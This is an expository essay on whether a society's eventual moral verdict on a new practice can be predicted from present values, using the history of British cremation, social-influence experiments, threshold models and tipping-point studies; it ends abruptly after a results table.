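# Can society's eventual moral verdict on a new option be predicted from its present values?

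## What it means for a moral verdict to be predictable

When a practice or technology first becomes available, the people who could use it often disagree about whether they should, as happened with in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise human eggs outside the body. Over years or decades, a society usually settles on a judgment, which shows in its opinion polls, laws and habits. Researchers in psychology, history, philosophy and other fields have asked whether a well-informed person could predict that judgment from the values people already hold. The philosopher John Danaher named the wider subject, the systematic study of how human values could change, in *Axiological Futurism* (2021).

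Cremation in Britain is a case with a known outcome. In January 1874 the surgeon Sir Henry Thompson published an essay urging the British to cremate their dead instead of burying them, mainly for public health, and he founded a society to promote the idea. According to the Cremation Society's *History of modern Cremation in the United Kingdom* (1974), the Home Secretary blocked the first crematorium in 1879 because he feared that it would help poisoners hide their crimes. Police later arrested William Price, a Welshman who claimed to be a Druid high priest, for trying to cremate his infant son. In 1884 the judge in his case ruled that cremation was legal if it caused no nuisance to others. In 1902, when Parliament passed an act to regulate cremation, fewer than one in a thousand of the dead were cremated, according to UK Parliament's *The start of a new way to end*. By 2024 the share was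 80.6%, according to the *death and cremation statistics* of the FBCA, the British federation of cremation authorities.

Most of the arguments about cremation were already in print in 1874, where an informed observer could have read them. Thompson had written about disease, the cost of funerals and the fear of premature burial. That same month a writer in The Spectator raised the danger of undetected poisoning, five years before the Home Secretary acted on it. The writer considered the religious objections meaningless but expected them to win anyway, predicting that the British "will reject Sir Henry's advice without scruple, or much discussion". This looked like a good forecast for a long time. As late as 1919 cremation followed only 0.35% of deaths, according to the historian Frances Knight in *Cremation and Christianity*. The forecast looks absurd today, but Gilman (2026), in *Thinking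 Historically about the Future*, warns against retelling the past as though it could only have ended one way, and against assuming that people can extrapolate the future because they can explain the past.

### Options, verdicts and values

A *new option* is a practice or technology that people could not choose before and on which they have no settled judgment. Cremation is ancient, but it was a new option in Victorian Britain. Nobody there could choose it, and the furnaces that made it quick and smokeless dated from the early 1870s. People had some grim associations with burning the dead (Knight mentions witches and heretics), but they had never had to judge an orderly cremation with a Christian service.

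A *verdict* is the stable moral judgment that a society reaches on an option, as shown in opinion, law and practice. It concerns whether the option is acceptable, so someone who wants to be buried can still share the verdict that cremation is acceptable. Rates of use are therefore imperfect evidence of a verdict. According to the FBCA, the cremation rate in 2024 was 83.0% of deaths in England and Wales, 74.5% in Scotland and 24.2% in Northern Ireland. Some of that gap may reflect moral or religious disapproval, but Northern Ireland also had no crematorium until 1961.

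*Present values* are the moral concerns people hold now, before they have debated the option, and the weight they give to each. The weights matter at least as much as the concerns themselves. Danaher's *The Mechanics of Moral Change* (2020) points out that societies with different moralities often share most of their values but rank them differently.

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans about 100 uses of artificial intelligence. Each participant saw 12 uses, ticked which of five qualities applied to each (risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, reducing accountability) and then rated how acceptable it was. The researchers predicted each use's average rating from its five qualities, using a formula fitted to the other 99 uses, and the predictions were very accurate. This is good evidence that moral judgments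 of new technology have a structure, but much weaker evidence about eventual verdicts, because participants gave the qualities and the ratings in the same sitting. A similar survey in 1874 would probably have found that people considered cremation unnatural and risky, and researchers could have used those answers to predict people's disapproval at the time, but not their later acceptance of it.

### Whether values fix the verdict, and whether anyone can foresee it

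People often confuse two questions about whether a moral verdict is predictable. The first is whether a society's present values fix the verdict, so that almost any plausible course of events would have led to it. The second is whether anyone could have forecast the verdict with the information available at the time.

A verdict is *underdetermined* when the same present values could have led to different verdicts. This usually happens because of *path dependence*, which means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small or chance ones. In *Historical contingency*, Ben-Menahem (1997) proposed a related idea, that an event is more contingent and less necessary the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. Contingency in this sense is separate from determinism, the doctrine that earlier states of the world settle everything that follows, because a slightly different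 start could reverse a society's verdict even in a fully deterministic world, and most possible paths could still lead to the same verdict in a world full of chance. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* makes the same point about whether an outcome was "bound to happen", which depends on whether most possible paths lead to it.

An option's novelty does not by itself make the verdict on it unpredictable, because new things can arise in regular ways. *Notes on Ernest Nagel's Philosophy of History* rejects a similar argument from novelty against determinism by pointing to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar traits.

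Northcott (2026) argues in *Historical Necessity* that claims of necessity are always relative. An outcome can be insensitive to one kind of change and sensitive to another. Cremation might well have become accepted even with a different judge in 1884, but it is harder to say whether it would have without the First World War. The Cremation Society's history credits the war with changing attitudes to death. Knight describes how mass bereavement weakened belief in hell, when a fading fear of hellfire was already making cremation less troubling to churchgoers. Saying that values "fix" a verdict therefore means little unless we specify which events could have gone differently.

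The two questions can have different answers, as two more cases, life insurance and cremation, help to show. Zelizer (2010), in *Human Values and the Market*, describes how many Americans at first rejected life insurance as a profanation because it put a price on a death, and how it became acceptable by the later nineteenth century. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, commenting on Zelizer's *Morals and Markets* (1979), observed that a purchase once thought shameful is now a moral obligation. In England, the churches split over cremation. Anglicans and Roman Catholics both believed in the resurrection of the body, yet according to Knight several Anglican bishops promoted cremation while the Catholic Church equated it with atheism and banned it until 1963.

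The table sorts examples by both questions. The placements are judgments, since nobody can rerun the nineteenth century.

| | An informed observer could forecast it | An informed observer could not forecast it |
|---|---|---|
| **Present values fix the verdict** | Thanking an AI assistant. Courtesy is an old norm, and this was the most acceptable of the 100 items that Eriksson and colleagues tested. | Life insurance in the United States. The duty to provide for a family may always have been going to win, but early disgust hid its strength. |
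| **Present values leave the verdict open** | Cremation among English Catholics, 1920–1960. Shared Christian beliefs allowed either answer, but anyone who knew Rome's position could guess theirs. | The legality of cremation in the 1880s. The same public lived under a Home Office refusal in 1879 and a favourable ruling in 1884. |

A verdict can be fixed and still be unforeseeable. The observer may not know how much weight people give to each concern, because people have never had to trade one against another. The relevant facts may also be unknown. In 1874, nobody in Britain had shown that a furnace could cremate a body without smoke or smell, or that doctors' certificates could address the worry that cremation would hide poisonings.

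In the Catholic case, by contrast, a forecaster in 1930 could have done well by asking who had the authority to decide and which way they leaned, without working out what Christian values implied. Catholics' practice closely followed the Church's rulings. The Cremation Society reports that 1,000 Catholics had been cremated by 1965, two years after the Pope lifted the ban on cremation, and 2,350 by 1966, when priests gained permission to hold services at crematoria.

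The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because a capable AI system might create new options far faster than any society has had to judge them. Its designers could tell it to favour the options that people would come to endorse, and proposals to have AI follow people's extrapolated values take a similar approach. This works only if there is something definite that people would come to endorse and the system can forecast it. If present values don't determine the verdict, the system could not work out what to do even from perfect knowledge of those values. Danaher notes that debates about AI risk often assume great technological change but fairly fixed human values, in which case the problem hardly comes up.

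### What a forecast can get right

A forecast about a verdict can concern its direction, its timing, the final level of support, or the law. These can differ considerably. The law permitted cremation from 1884, but the Woking crematorium carried out only three cremations in 1885, so a forecaster could have been right about the law and wrong for decades about public support.

A forecast without a date is hard to prove wrong. In 1879 The Spectator reported a speech by a bishop who preferred burial but said that cremation might ultimately have to be adopted. He had the direction right, but because he gave no date, he could not have been proved wrong in any year. Conditional forecasts can also be hard to score. In July 1874 the Bishop of Lincoln, Christopher Wordsworth, preached that cremation would undermine belief in the resurrection and cause "a most disastrous social revolution", in the words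 of a press report, *Novelties for Sermons* (1874). A writer in The Spectator replied that if science showed cremation to be good for human health, a living Christianity would soon make it as Christian a rite as burial. The churches did largely come to accept cremation, and in 1919 a later Bishop of Lincoln was himself cremated. But the health argument rested partly on the belief that bad air from corpses spread infection, which doctors have since abandoned, so it is unclear whether the condition was ever met.

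Sir John Cameron, president of the Cremation Society from 1960 to 1968, forecast that cremations would equal burials before 1970. Anyone could check this forecast, and it proved correct. He made it by projecting forward the share of cremations, which had been rising by about two percentage points a year. Forecasting the verdict in 1874 would have been harder, because by the time Cameron made his forecast, millions of people had already shown their preference.

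Careful forecasters give probabilities, and a single outcome is weak evidence against a probability. If someone gives a new option an 80% chance of acceptance and society rejects it, the forecast may still have been sensible. The test is *calibration* over many forecasts, which means that events given an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time.

Suppose societies eventually accept ten of twenty new options. One forecaster gives ten options an 80% chance of acceptance and the other ten a 20% chance, and societies accept eight from the first group and two from the second. Another forecaster gives every option a 50% chance. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first forecaster's probabilities help distinguish the options that societies will accept from those they will reject. The first forecaster also has the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.25. This score is the average squared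 difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, so lower is better.

Forecasts of the level of support need a different comparison. The *no-change benchmark* is the forecast that opinion will stay where it is, and a useful method has to beat it. Here are three invented options, with support in percent and errors in percentage points:

| Option | Support now | Forecast for ten years on | Actual support then | Error of the forecast | Error of "no change" |
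|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 34 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 55 | 44 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 60 | 66 | 70 | 4 | 10 |
| Average | | | | 7 | 5 |

The forecaster got the direction right for two options out of three but still did worse than a forecast of no change. The difficulty of beating that benchmark depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. A no-change forecast of the British cremation rate made in 1902 would have been off by less than half a percentage point in 1919 and by about 73 points in 2010.

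Some philosophers doubt that anyone can do much better. Regina Rini argued in 2015 that we know moral attitudes will change but not which ones or how. Her example was temperance, a moral crusade in America a century earlier that has left hardly a trace. Danaher partly concedes this sort of doubt, saying that the aim is to map the paths values might take so that people can plan for them, which doesn't require precise forecasts. Such a map may well be useful for planning, but a map of possibilities cannot beat a benchmark, so it does little to show that verdicts are predictable.

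According to the forum discussion *Predicting Future Morality*, the economist Robin Hanson thinks that changing circumstances explain recent moral change better than progress in moral reasoning does. If attitudes also lag behind circumstances, as the discussion proposes, a forecaster could watch circumstances to predict moral change before attitudes shift. One commenter noticed that people who try this tend to predict that everyone will come to agree with them. The commenter suggested asking forecasters for a predicted change that they do not already favour, which seems a sensible check.

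### What would count as evidence

Three kinds of finding would support predictability:

- Forecasts that people registered in advance and that then beat the no-change benchmark. These show that someone can foresee verdicts. They do not show that values fix them, since the forecaster may simply have known the institutions well.
- Agreement between societies that reached their verdicts independently. Real independence is rare. Thompson took up cremation after seeing an Italian apparatus at the Vienna Exposition of 1873, and by 1936 campaigners from eleven European countries were meeting in Prague to coordinate.
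- Verdicts that survive shocks such as a scandal, a ban or a hostile ruling. Cremation in Britain outlasted the refusal of 1879.

Two kinds would count against it:

- Identical populations that diverge. This is the most direct sign of underdetermination, and it more or less requires an experiment. Northern Ireland and England are a poor substitute, since they differ in religion and in how long people have had a crematorium within reach.
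- Lasting reversals after chance events. It is easy to overrate a colourful event here. The Price trial changed the law, but two years earlier a Captain Hanham had cremated his wife and mother on his Dorset estate and the Home Office had done nothing, so another test case might have come along before long.

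## Experiments in which separate groups form opinions on the same questions

Identical populations don't occur in history, so sociologists create small ones to see whether they diverge. In a *multiple-worlds experiment*, researchers randomly assign people to separate groups, called worlds, and ask everyone the same questions. People answer in turn, seeing the earlier answers from their own world but none from the others. Random assignment gives the worlds roughly the same mix of values at the start, so if their answers end up far apart, differences in initial values cannot explain the gap.

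Randomly assigned groups differ somewhat by chance, so researchers also run an independent condition, in which people see nobody else's choices. This condition shows how much groups would differ without any influence. It also shows which option people prefer when they judge alone, which is the closest these experiments come to inferring a verdict directly from present values.

### Songs

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports the best-known example, usually called Music Lab. Its 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. Some participants were placed in separate groups, called influence worlds, where they could also see how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song. There were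 two experiments, each with eight influence worlds. The first showed the songs in a grid in random order. The second listed them with the most downloaded at the top, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

A song's share of downloads varied more between influence worlds than between random halves of the independent group, and showing the songs in a ranked list increased this variation. The songs that people liked best in the independent condition rarely did badly in any world, and the least liked rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success. Salganik and colleagues concluded that such markets have "inherent limits on the predictability of outcomes", however skilled or well informed the forecaster. If moral verdicts work the same way, even a perfect model of people's values would not be enough to predict them.

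Later analyses of the same data make this conclusion look too strong. The sociologist van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, pointed out that the original study measured the size of a song's success, not its rank. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the ranking from the independent condition. The later half matched better in 15 of the 16 worlds, which means the rankings were moving back towards what people liked when they chose alone. In the first experiment, the later halves matched the independent ranking about as well as a fresh sample of independent downloads did.

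Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, used correlations to measure how well the first 30 people in each world predicted what everyone after them downloaded. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When the songs appeared in a random grid, the first 30 people predicted later downloads poorly (0.32) and the independent condition predicted them well (0.74). When the list put popular songs on top, the first 30 people were the better predictor (0.72 against 0.56). Page layout therefore largely determined whether much the same audience, choosing among the same songs, followed its own tastes or the first people's choices.

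In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts turned the charts upside down partway through a similar experiment with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But van de Rijt looked at the 20 pairs in which a worse song had swapped places with a better one, and found that the better song was gaining ground in every pair. Even the original top song was downloaded more often by later participants than the song that replaced it in both worlds, though in one of them only by 75 downloads to 74.

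### Political issues

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) applied the design used with music to politics. They recruited 4,581 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, for two experiments with the same 20 statements. The statements concerned unfamiliar issues that might one day become controversial, such as robot lawyers, genetic information and a ban on cryptocurrencies. The researchers had tested the statements beforehand to find issues on which people had few settled opinions.

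Each experiment had eight worlds with influence and two without. In the influence worlds, participants saw which party had been more likely to agree with a statement so far, and the text appeared in that party's colour. They did not see how large the gap was. They then gave their own opinion, which updated the display for the next person.

The first experiment was a survey of 2,271 participants. In the two independent worlds, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement. In the influence worlds they often did, but not in a consistent direction. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. For example, in two worlds Democrats favoured the statement about genetic information and Republicans opposed it, while in two others the sides were reversed. Across all pairs of influence worlds, the party more likely to agree changed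 49% of the time, so the result in one world was no better than a coin toss for predicting the result in another.

Influence on any one person was fairly modest. In the influence worlds 62% of answers matched the position of the person's party, compared with 51% in the independent worlds. This was enough to make the earliest answers matter a great deal. The gap between the parties among the first ten people in a world had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. The gap in the independent worlds had a correlation of only 0.18 with the gap in the influence worlds. (Macy and colleagues elsewhere give this second figure as 0.43, which is still well below 0.67.)

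A forecaster here would have predicted the outcome badly from everyone's private opinions at the start, but fairly well from the first ten answers.

Opinions on different issues also grouped together differently from world to world. On average, the correlations between pairs of opinions in one influence world explained only 3% of the variation in those correlations in another. A pollster who surveyed just one of these worlds would have found a neat set of party positions and might well have attributed them to deep differences in values.

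In the second experiment, 2,310 people competed for $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement in a separate survey. Before giving their own opinion, they had to pick an explanation for their party's position and make a prediction. The researchers expected this to strengthen social influence, but it weakened it, and 38% of predictions went against the pattern on the screen. This time the independent worlds predicted the outcome better (0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42).

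Macy and colleagues think that explaining a party's position drew people's attention to the content of the issue and away from the crowd. That would be mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to predict moral verdicts, since public argument also makes people look for reasons. But the researchers had not predicted the effect, and choosing one of three explanations from a list is very different from debating in public.

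Both experiments concern which party backs an issue, not whether society as a whole accepts it. The researchers measured the share of Democrats who agreed minus the share of Republicans who agreed, which can reverse while overall opinion stays the same. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans accept robot lawyers in one world, and the figures are swapped in another, half the public accepts them in both worlds, assuming the parties are equal in size. The experiments are good evidence that chance can decide which party takes up a new issue, but much weaker evidence that chance decides society's verdict, although a party's position may later affect the law if that party wins power.

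### When an early lead can last

The Music Lab worlds drifted back towards independent opinion, but the worlds in Macy and colleagues' political experiments showed no sign of doing so. Macy and colleagues attribute the difference to what participants could see. In Music Lab, each person who ignored the charts changed the download counts slightly, which weakened the signal for the next person. In the political experiments, the display changed only when the other party took the lead, so one dissenter usually had no effect on it.

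In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) worked out a more general condition for when an early lead can last. In their model, people choose in turn between two options, A and B. A is less appealing, meaning that fewer people would choose it if the two were equally popular. *Lock-in* is a lasting majority for A.

The model starts from an *influence curve*, which gives the probability that the next person chooses A for each share of earlier choices that A has received. Suppose A has 80% of the choices so far, but at that level of popularity the next person chooses it only 60% of the time. A's share will then fall. As it falls, the probability of choosing A may fall too, and the share settles only where the two are equal. A majority for A can therefore last only if, somewhere above 50%, the curve gives A a probability higher than its current share. (Threshold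 models, in which each person joins once enough others have, are a special case.)

Estimating a whole influence curve takes a lot of data. Gelastopoulos and colleagues showed that two numbers from the middle of the curve are often enough:

- The *difference in inherent appeal*, d, is how much more likely people are to choose B than A when the two are equally popular. If 55% would choose B and 45% would choose A, then d is 0.1.
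- The *marginal majority effect*, M, is the jump in the probability of choosing A when A goes from slightly behind to slightly ahead. It arises when some people go with whichever option is leading, however small the lead.

When A is just ahead, the next person chooses it with probability (1 − d + M) / 2, which is more than one half exactly when M is greater than d. A narrow lead for A can then sustain itself, so lock-in is possible. If M is smaller than d, a narrow lead tends to shrink.

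In the researchers' own example, M is 0.2 and d is 0.1. The next person chooses A with probability 0.45 when the options are level, and with probability 0.55 when A is just ahead. Lock-in is possible, and its probability is at least:

2(M − d)(1 − d) / [(1 − d)(1 − d + M) + 2M] = 0.18 / 1.39 ≈ 13%

The formula gives a minimum because it counts only the histories in which A never falls behind, and A can also fall behind early and recover. Starting from a tie, A takes the lead with probability 0.45. Once A is one choice ahead, it has at least an 18% chance of never dropping back to a tie, by a standard result about random walks. If it drops back, its odds are the same as at the start. Calling the overall chance p, this gives p = 0.45 × (0.18 + 0.82p), so p is about 0.13.

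Now suppose that M is still 0.2 but d is 0.3. Even when A is just ahead, the next person chooses it only 45% of the time, so its lead shrinks. M and d cannot add up to more than 1, so M cannot exceed d when d is above 0.5. An option that more than three-quarters of people would choose on equal terms is therefore safe from this kind of lock-in. It can still be locked out if influence grows steeply enough as an option becomes more popular. That kind of lock-in doesn't require a jump at 50%, and the winner tends to get almost all the choices.

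Gelastopoulos and colleagues checked the condition against three earlier experiments. Two were Macy's survey and a 2021 experiment by Vincenz Frey and van de Rijt that rewarded correct answers to trivia questions about geometry, art and visual puzzles. The third, first reported in van de Rijt's 2019 paper, was designed to give the less appealing option the best possible chance.

For that experiment, van de Rijt recruited 5,068 people online and asked them seven questions, each with two options. Most were matters of taste, such as wallpaper, music and modern art, but others involved a fictional election, two environmental proposals and a visual test. When people judged alone, between 31% and 41% chose the less appealing option. In the main condition, van de Rijt gave that option a false lead of about 93%, with more than a hundred invented votes for it and fewer than ten against. The first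 hundred participants split about evenly. As the false lead shrank, more of the later participants chose the other option, which ended with a majority on all seven questions.

| Experiment | Questions | What people saw | Questions with lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| van de Rijt | 7, mostly matters of taste | The number of votes for each option | None |
| Macy and colleagues (survey) | 20 political statements | Which party was more likely to agree | All but one |
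| Frey and van de Rijt | 30 trivia questions | The number of votes for each answer | Fewer than half |

Across the three experiments, lock-in occurred on 28 of the 29 questions where M was greater than d, and on 5 of the 26 where it was not. (Two questions had too little data to estimate M.) The pattern also holds for individual worlds, with lock-in in 103 of 280 where M was greater than d and in 8 of 249 where it was not.

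The fit is impressive, but the researchers estimated M and d from the same data in which they looked for lock-in. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the condition explains past outcomes than that anyone could have forecast them. When they used separate data for the two steps, the support was moderate. They also counted a question as locked in if A had a majority at the end of even one world, and some of those majorities might not have lasted. The trivia worlds were also small, with at most 100 people each.

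In Macy's data, lock-in means that the party less inclined to agree with a statement ended up more likely to agree with it, which again concerns the sides that parties take. The trivia questions are therefore the only ones on which a group as a whole settled on the less appealing answer. None of the three experiments shows lock-in on whether a society accepts a new practice.

### From songs and surveys to moral verdicts

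If moral verdicts follow this model, chance has the most influence on those where people are closely divided. In van de Rijt's experiment, four of the seven questions had a clear jump of between 0.055 and 0.17 at the halfway point. The jump exceeded 0.15 for 8 of the 28 trivia questions with enough data. With a jump of 0.15, the condition for lock-in holds only when independent opinion is split more evenly than 57.5% to 42.5%. A forecaster who found that 70% of people rejected a new option when they judged alone would have little reason to worry about a narrow early majority in its favour.

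M probably varies with the kind of question. Gelastopoulos and colleagues found larger effects for geometry, where people were often unsure and others might know better, than for visual puzzles. The effects were also weaker for matters of taste. For moral questions, the effect could be large or small. Someone who has never thought about a new reproductive technology may treat the majority's view as useful information, while someone with firm religious beliefs may not care what the majority thinks. Researchers could measure M for such questions fairly easily by asking people about unfamiliar practices and varying which side appears narrowly ahead.

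The marginal majority effect tends to produce narrow majorities, perhaps between 50% and 60%. It might help explain why a society stays almost evenly divided with one side slightly ahead, but it is a poor explanation for a lopsided verdict such as the British acceptance of cremation.

These experiments probably overstate how unpredictable moral verdicts are, because the participants' opinions were mild. Macy and colleagues chose issues that people had barely considered, and they accept that strong religious and ideological commitments shape opinion on subjects such as reproductive rights. Even an unfamiliar option can touch on old commitments, as cremation did for Victorian Christians.

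The lack of real stakes may have the opposite effect. Nobody lost a friend, a job or an election by disagreeing with the majority, and participants couldn't argue with one another or organise. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and media attention add to it. Van de Rijt likewise thinks lasting lock-in usually comes more from constraints on people's choices, such as punishment for dissent or lack of access to the alternative, than from a wish to follow the crowd.

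He tested one such constraint in a further condition with the same false lead, where participants saw only the options that two earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the new participant could choose only that one. The less appealing option now kept its majority on two of the seven questions, the election and the environmental proposals. A ban on a new practice works similarly, because people who never see the practice have little opportunity to change their minds about it. Northern Ireland's long wait for a crematorium may have had the same effect.

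The largest difference is in timescale. Each participant answered each question once, within a single session, and the model treats the appeal of the two options as fixed, which it rarely is over decades. In 1874 most British people would presumably have preferred burial even if they had judged alone, and a model with that preference built in would have forecast burial indefinitely. Cremation eventually became more common because its appeal changed along with technology and religious belief. These experiments can show that chance sometimes determines the outcome when values and circumstances stay the same, but not how often early chance events still matter after fifty years of such changes.

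Nobody can run a country through the same fifty years several times, but a forecaster could try it with *simulated respondents*, which a language model plays by answering as members of a population would. Hashemi and colleagues tested part of this idea by repeating the Music Lab design with 13 language models. They gave each simulated participant an age, a gender, a country and favourite kinds of music, and asked it to recommend songs based on their titles and lyrics.

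Most of the simulated populations followed the crowd more than people had. In all 13 models, when popular songs appeared at the top of the list, the first 30 participants' recommendations predicted later ones better than independent judgment did. Unlike the human populations, the simulated ones did not reliably drift back towards independent opinion. The comparison is rough because people had listened to different songs, and had downloaded rather than recommended them. Models that scored higher on general tests also strayed less from independent judgment. Still, with most of these models, a forecaster simulating a moral debate would probably overestimate how much the verdict depended on chance.

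## Threshold models and experiments on tipping points

In a real moral dispute, unlike in the experiments with songs and political statements, the first people to support a new practice may suffer for it, so many wait until others support it too. A person's *threshold* is the share of others who must act or speak before that person joins them. William Price, who tried to cremate his son when cremation was almost unknown in Britain, had a threshold close to zero. Someone who would accept cremation only after most of their neighbours had accepted it has a threshold above 50%.

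Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled how a crowd behaves when each person has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins. In his example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. The two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 riot.

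If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the person with threshold 0 still breaks a window, but nobody follows because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51, and the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although the two crowds are almost identical.

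Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share who have joined by round t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and joining stops when F(r) = r.

Real thresholds are unlikely to be evenly spaced, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25 in a crowd of 100. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, is below about 12.2, at most about six people riot. Just above 12.2, nearly everyone does, because a wider spread includes more people who will riot when few or no others have.

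Chance also determines who is present. Suppose the thresholds of a whole city follow the staircase distribution, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of crowds will contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% will contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. More than half of the crowds will therefore end with at most one rioter, so two cities with the same values could have very different histories.

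Thresholds describe people's behaviour, which can differ from their moral judgments. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think it right to break the law but joined in to avoid losing status. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict that a practice would spread but be wrong about whether people approved of it.

### Hidden preferences

People may also hide their views until enough others have spoken. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*, which means publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one. In his model in *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), a person choosing between the government and the opposition weighs the social rewards of each side, which grow with its support, against the discomfort of being insincere. People who strongly dislike the government switch while the opposition is still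 small, and those with milder objections wait for it to grow.

Public opinion can therefore stay still while private opinion moves a long way. In Granovetter's second crowd, an observer sees one rioter and cannot tell from the crowd's behaviour how close it is to a full riot. If one of the two people with threshold 2 became willing to join a single rioter, all 100 would riot.

Kuran's evidence comes from revolutions that surprised even people who had strong reasons to anticipate them. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study judged his position to be very secure. In December 1978, aides of Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile in France, were still looking for a country that would take him when his visa expired in April 1979. The Shah left Iran in January 1979. Afterwards the revolution looked inevitable, because its success brought hidden grievances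 into the open. Kuran chose these revolutions because nobody had expected them, so his cases show that such surprises happen but not how often.

An anonymous survey would help, since Kuran defines a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot. But it would show only which side people prefer, and the forecaster would also need to know how many others must express that preference publicly before each person will.

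### How a little randomness can make a group predictable

Granovetter's people are oddly exact. Someone with a threshold of 26 never joins 25 others, however long they wait. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced this rule with a probability. If T is a person's threshold and L is the current level of participation, both in percent, the probability of taking part in the next round is:

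1 / (1 + e^(0.2(T − L)))

Someone whose threshold is 5 points above the current level of participation has a 27% chance of taking part anyway. At 20 points above, the chance is about 2%. People who take part can also drop out later.

This randomness made groups easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko drew 100 random groups of 100 people from Granovetter's bell curve, with the standard deviation at the critical value of 12.2. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest did not. With the added randomness, participation rose to 100%, and the differences between groups almost disappeared within 25 rounds.

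The reason is that, with exact thresholds, a group stalls when no one left has a threshold low enough to join, and where these gaps fall depends on chance. When people sometimes act early, a few of them can carry the group across a gap by raising participation enough to meet other people's thresholds. Dropping out by mistake matters less, because once most people have joined, anyone who leaves will usually see participation far above their threshold and return. Large groups have more people who happen to join early. In groups of ten, outcomes stayed nearly as unpredictable as they were with exact thresholds.

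This helps a forecaster who knows how much people want a change on average, because small chance differences in a large group's make-up matter less. But randomness makes the outcome harder to predict in groups with too few people willing to start. These groups reliably fail when thresholds are exact, but with randomness, several people sometimes happen to act early at once and set off the rest, so some groups succeed. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that this might explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. Their evidence comes entirely from simulation, and a government that quickly arrested early protesters might prevent these coincidences.

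### Overturning a convention

A *tipping point* is the level of support beyond which a change spreads on its own through the rest of a population. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested whether a committed minority could push a group past this point. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired people at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face, and both players typed a name for it. Each player earned 10 cents if the two names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't (*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018).

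Every group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers then began using a different name and never gave it up. In five groups, confederates made up at most 21% of the players, and by the end an average of only 6% of the other players used the new name. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25% to 31%, and at least 72% of the other players adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

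The figure of 25% has since become popular, but Centola and colleagues did not expect it to be universal. In their model, players remember their last 12 or so encounters and use the name they have met most often, which puts the tipping point at about 24%. It would be about 40% if they remembered 100 encounters, and below 10% if agreeing on the new name paid twice as much as agreeing on the old one. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, a review by Andrighetto and Vriens (2022), reports tipping points from 3% to 40% in other models. The forum post *Social tipping points are probably overrated* sensibly objects that different issues, cultures and periods are unlikely to share one round number.

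The names were also arbitrary, so players' values gave them no reason to prefer one. It is unsurprising, then, that a stubborn minority could decide which name the group adopted. A new medical practice may have stubborn minorities both for and against it.

### A norm that outlives its support

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied a norm that becomes harmful as people's preferences change. They divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, nearly all with 20 members. In each round, students met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, which became the norm. Then the payoffs of randomly chosen members began to favour green, until everyone would have been better off if the whole society had switched. The students knew in advance that this would happen and how quickly.

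Students who chose a different colour from their partner paid a penalty. It was larger when more of the society was choosing the other colour, so the first people to switch paid the most. The researchers calculated the tipping point as:

0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

Here b is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty. The tipping point is 43% when b is 14% of p, and 30% when b is 40% of p.

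Some people will switch earlier because they expect others to follow. In the model, a person who expects to bring the change forward by γ rounds has a threshold of 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ) × b/p. If the tipping point is 43%, someone who expects to bring the change forward by two rounds will switch once 29% of the others have. If the tipping point is 30%, the same person's threshold is below zero, so they will go first. With plausible expectations, the model predicts that societies will change if the tipping point is below about 35% and will usually keep the old norm otherwise.

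| Condition | Tipping point | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from switching | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
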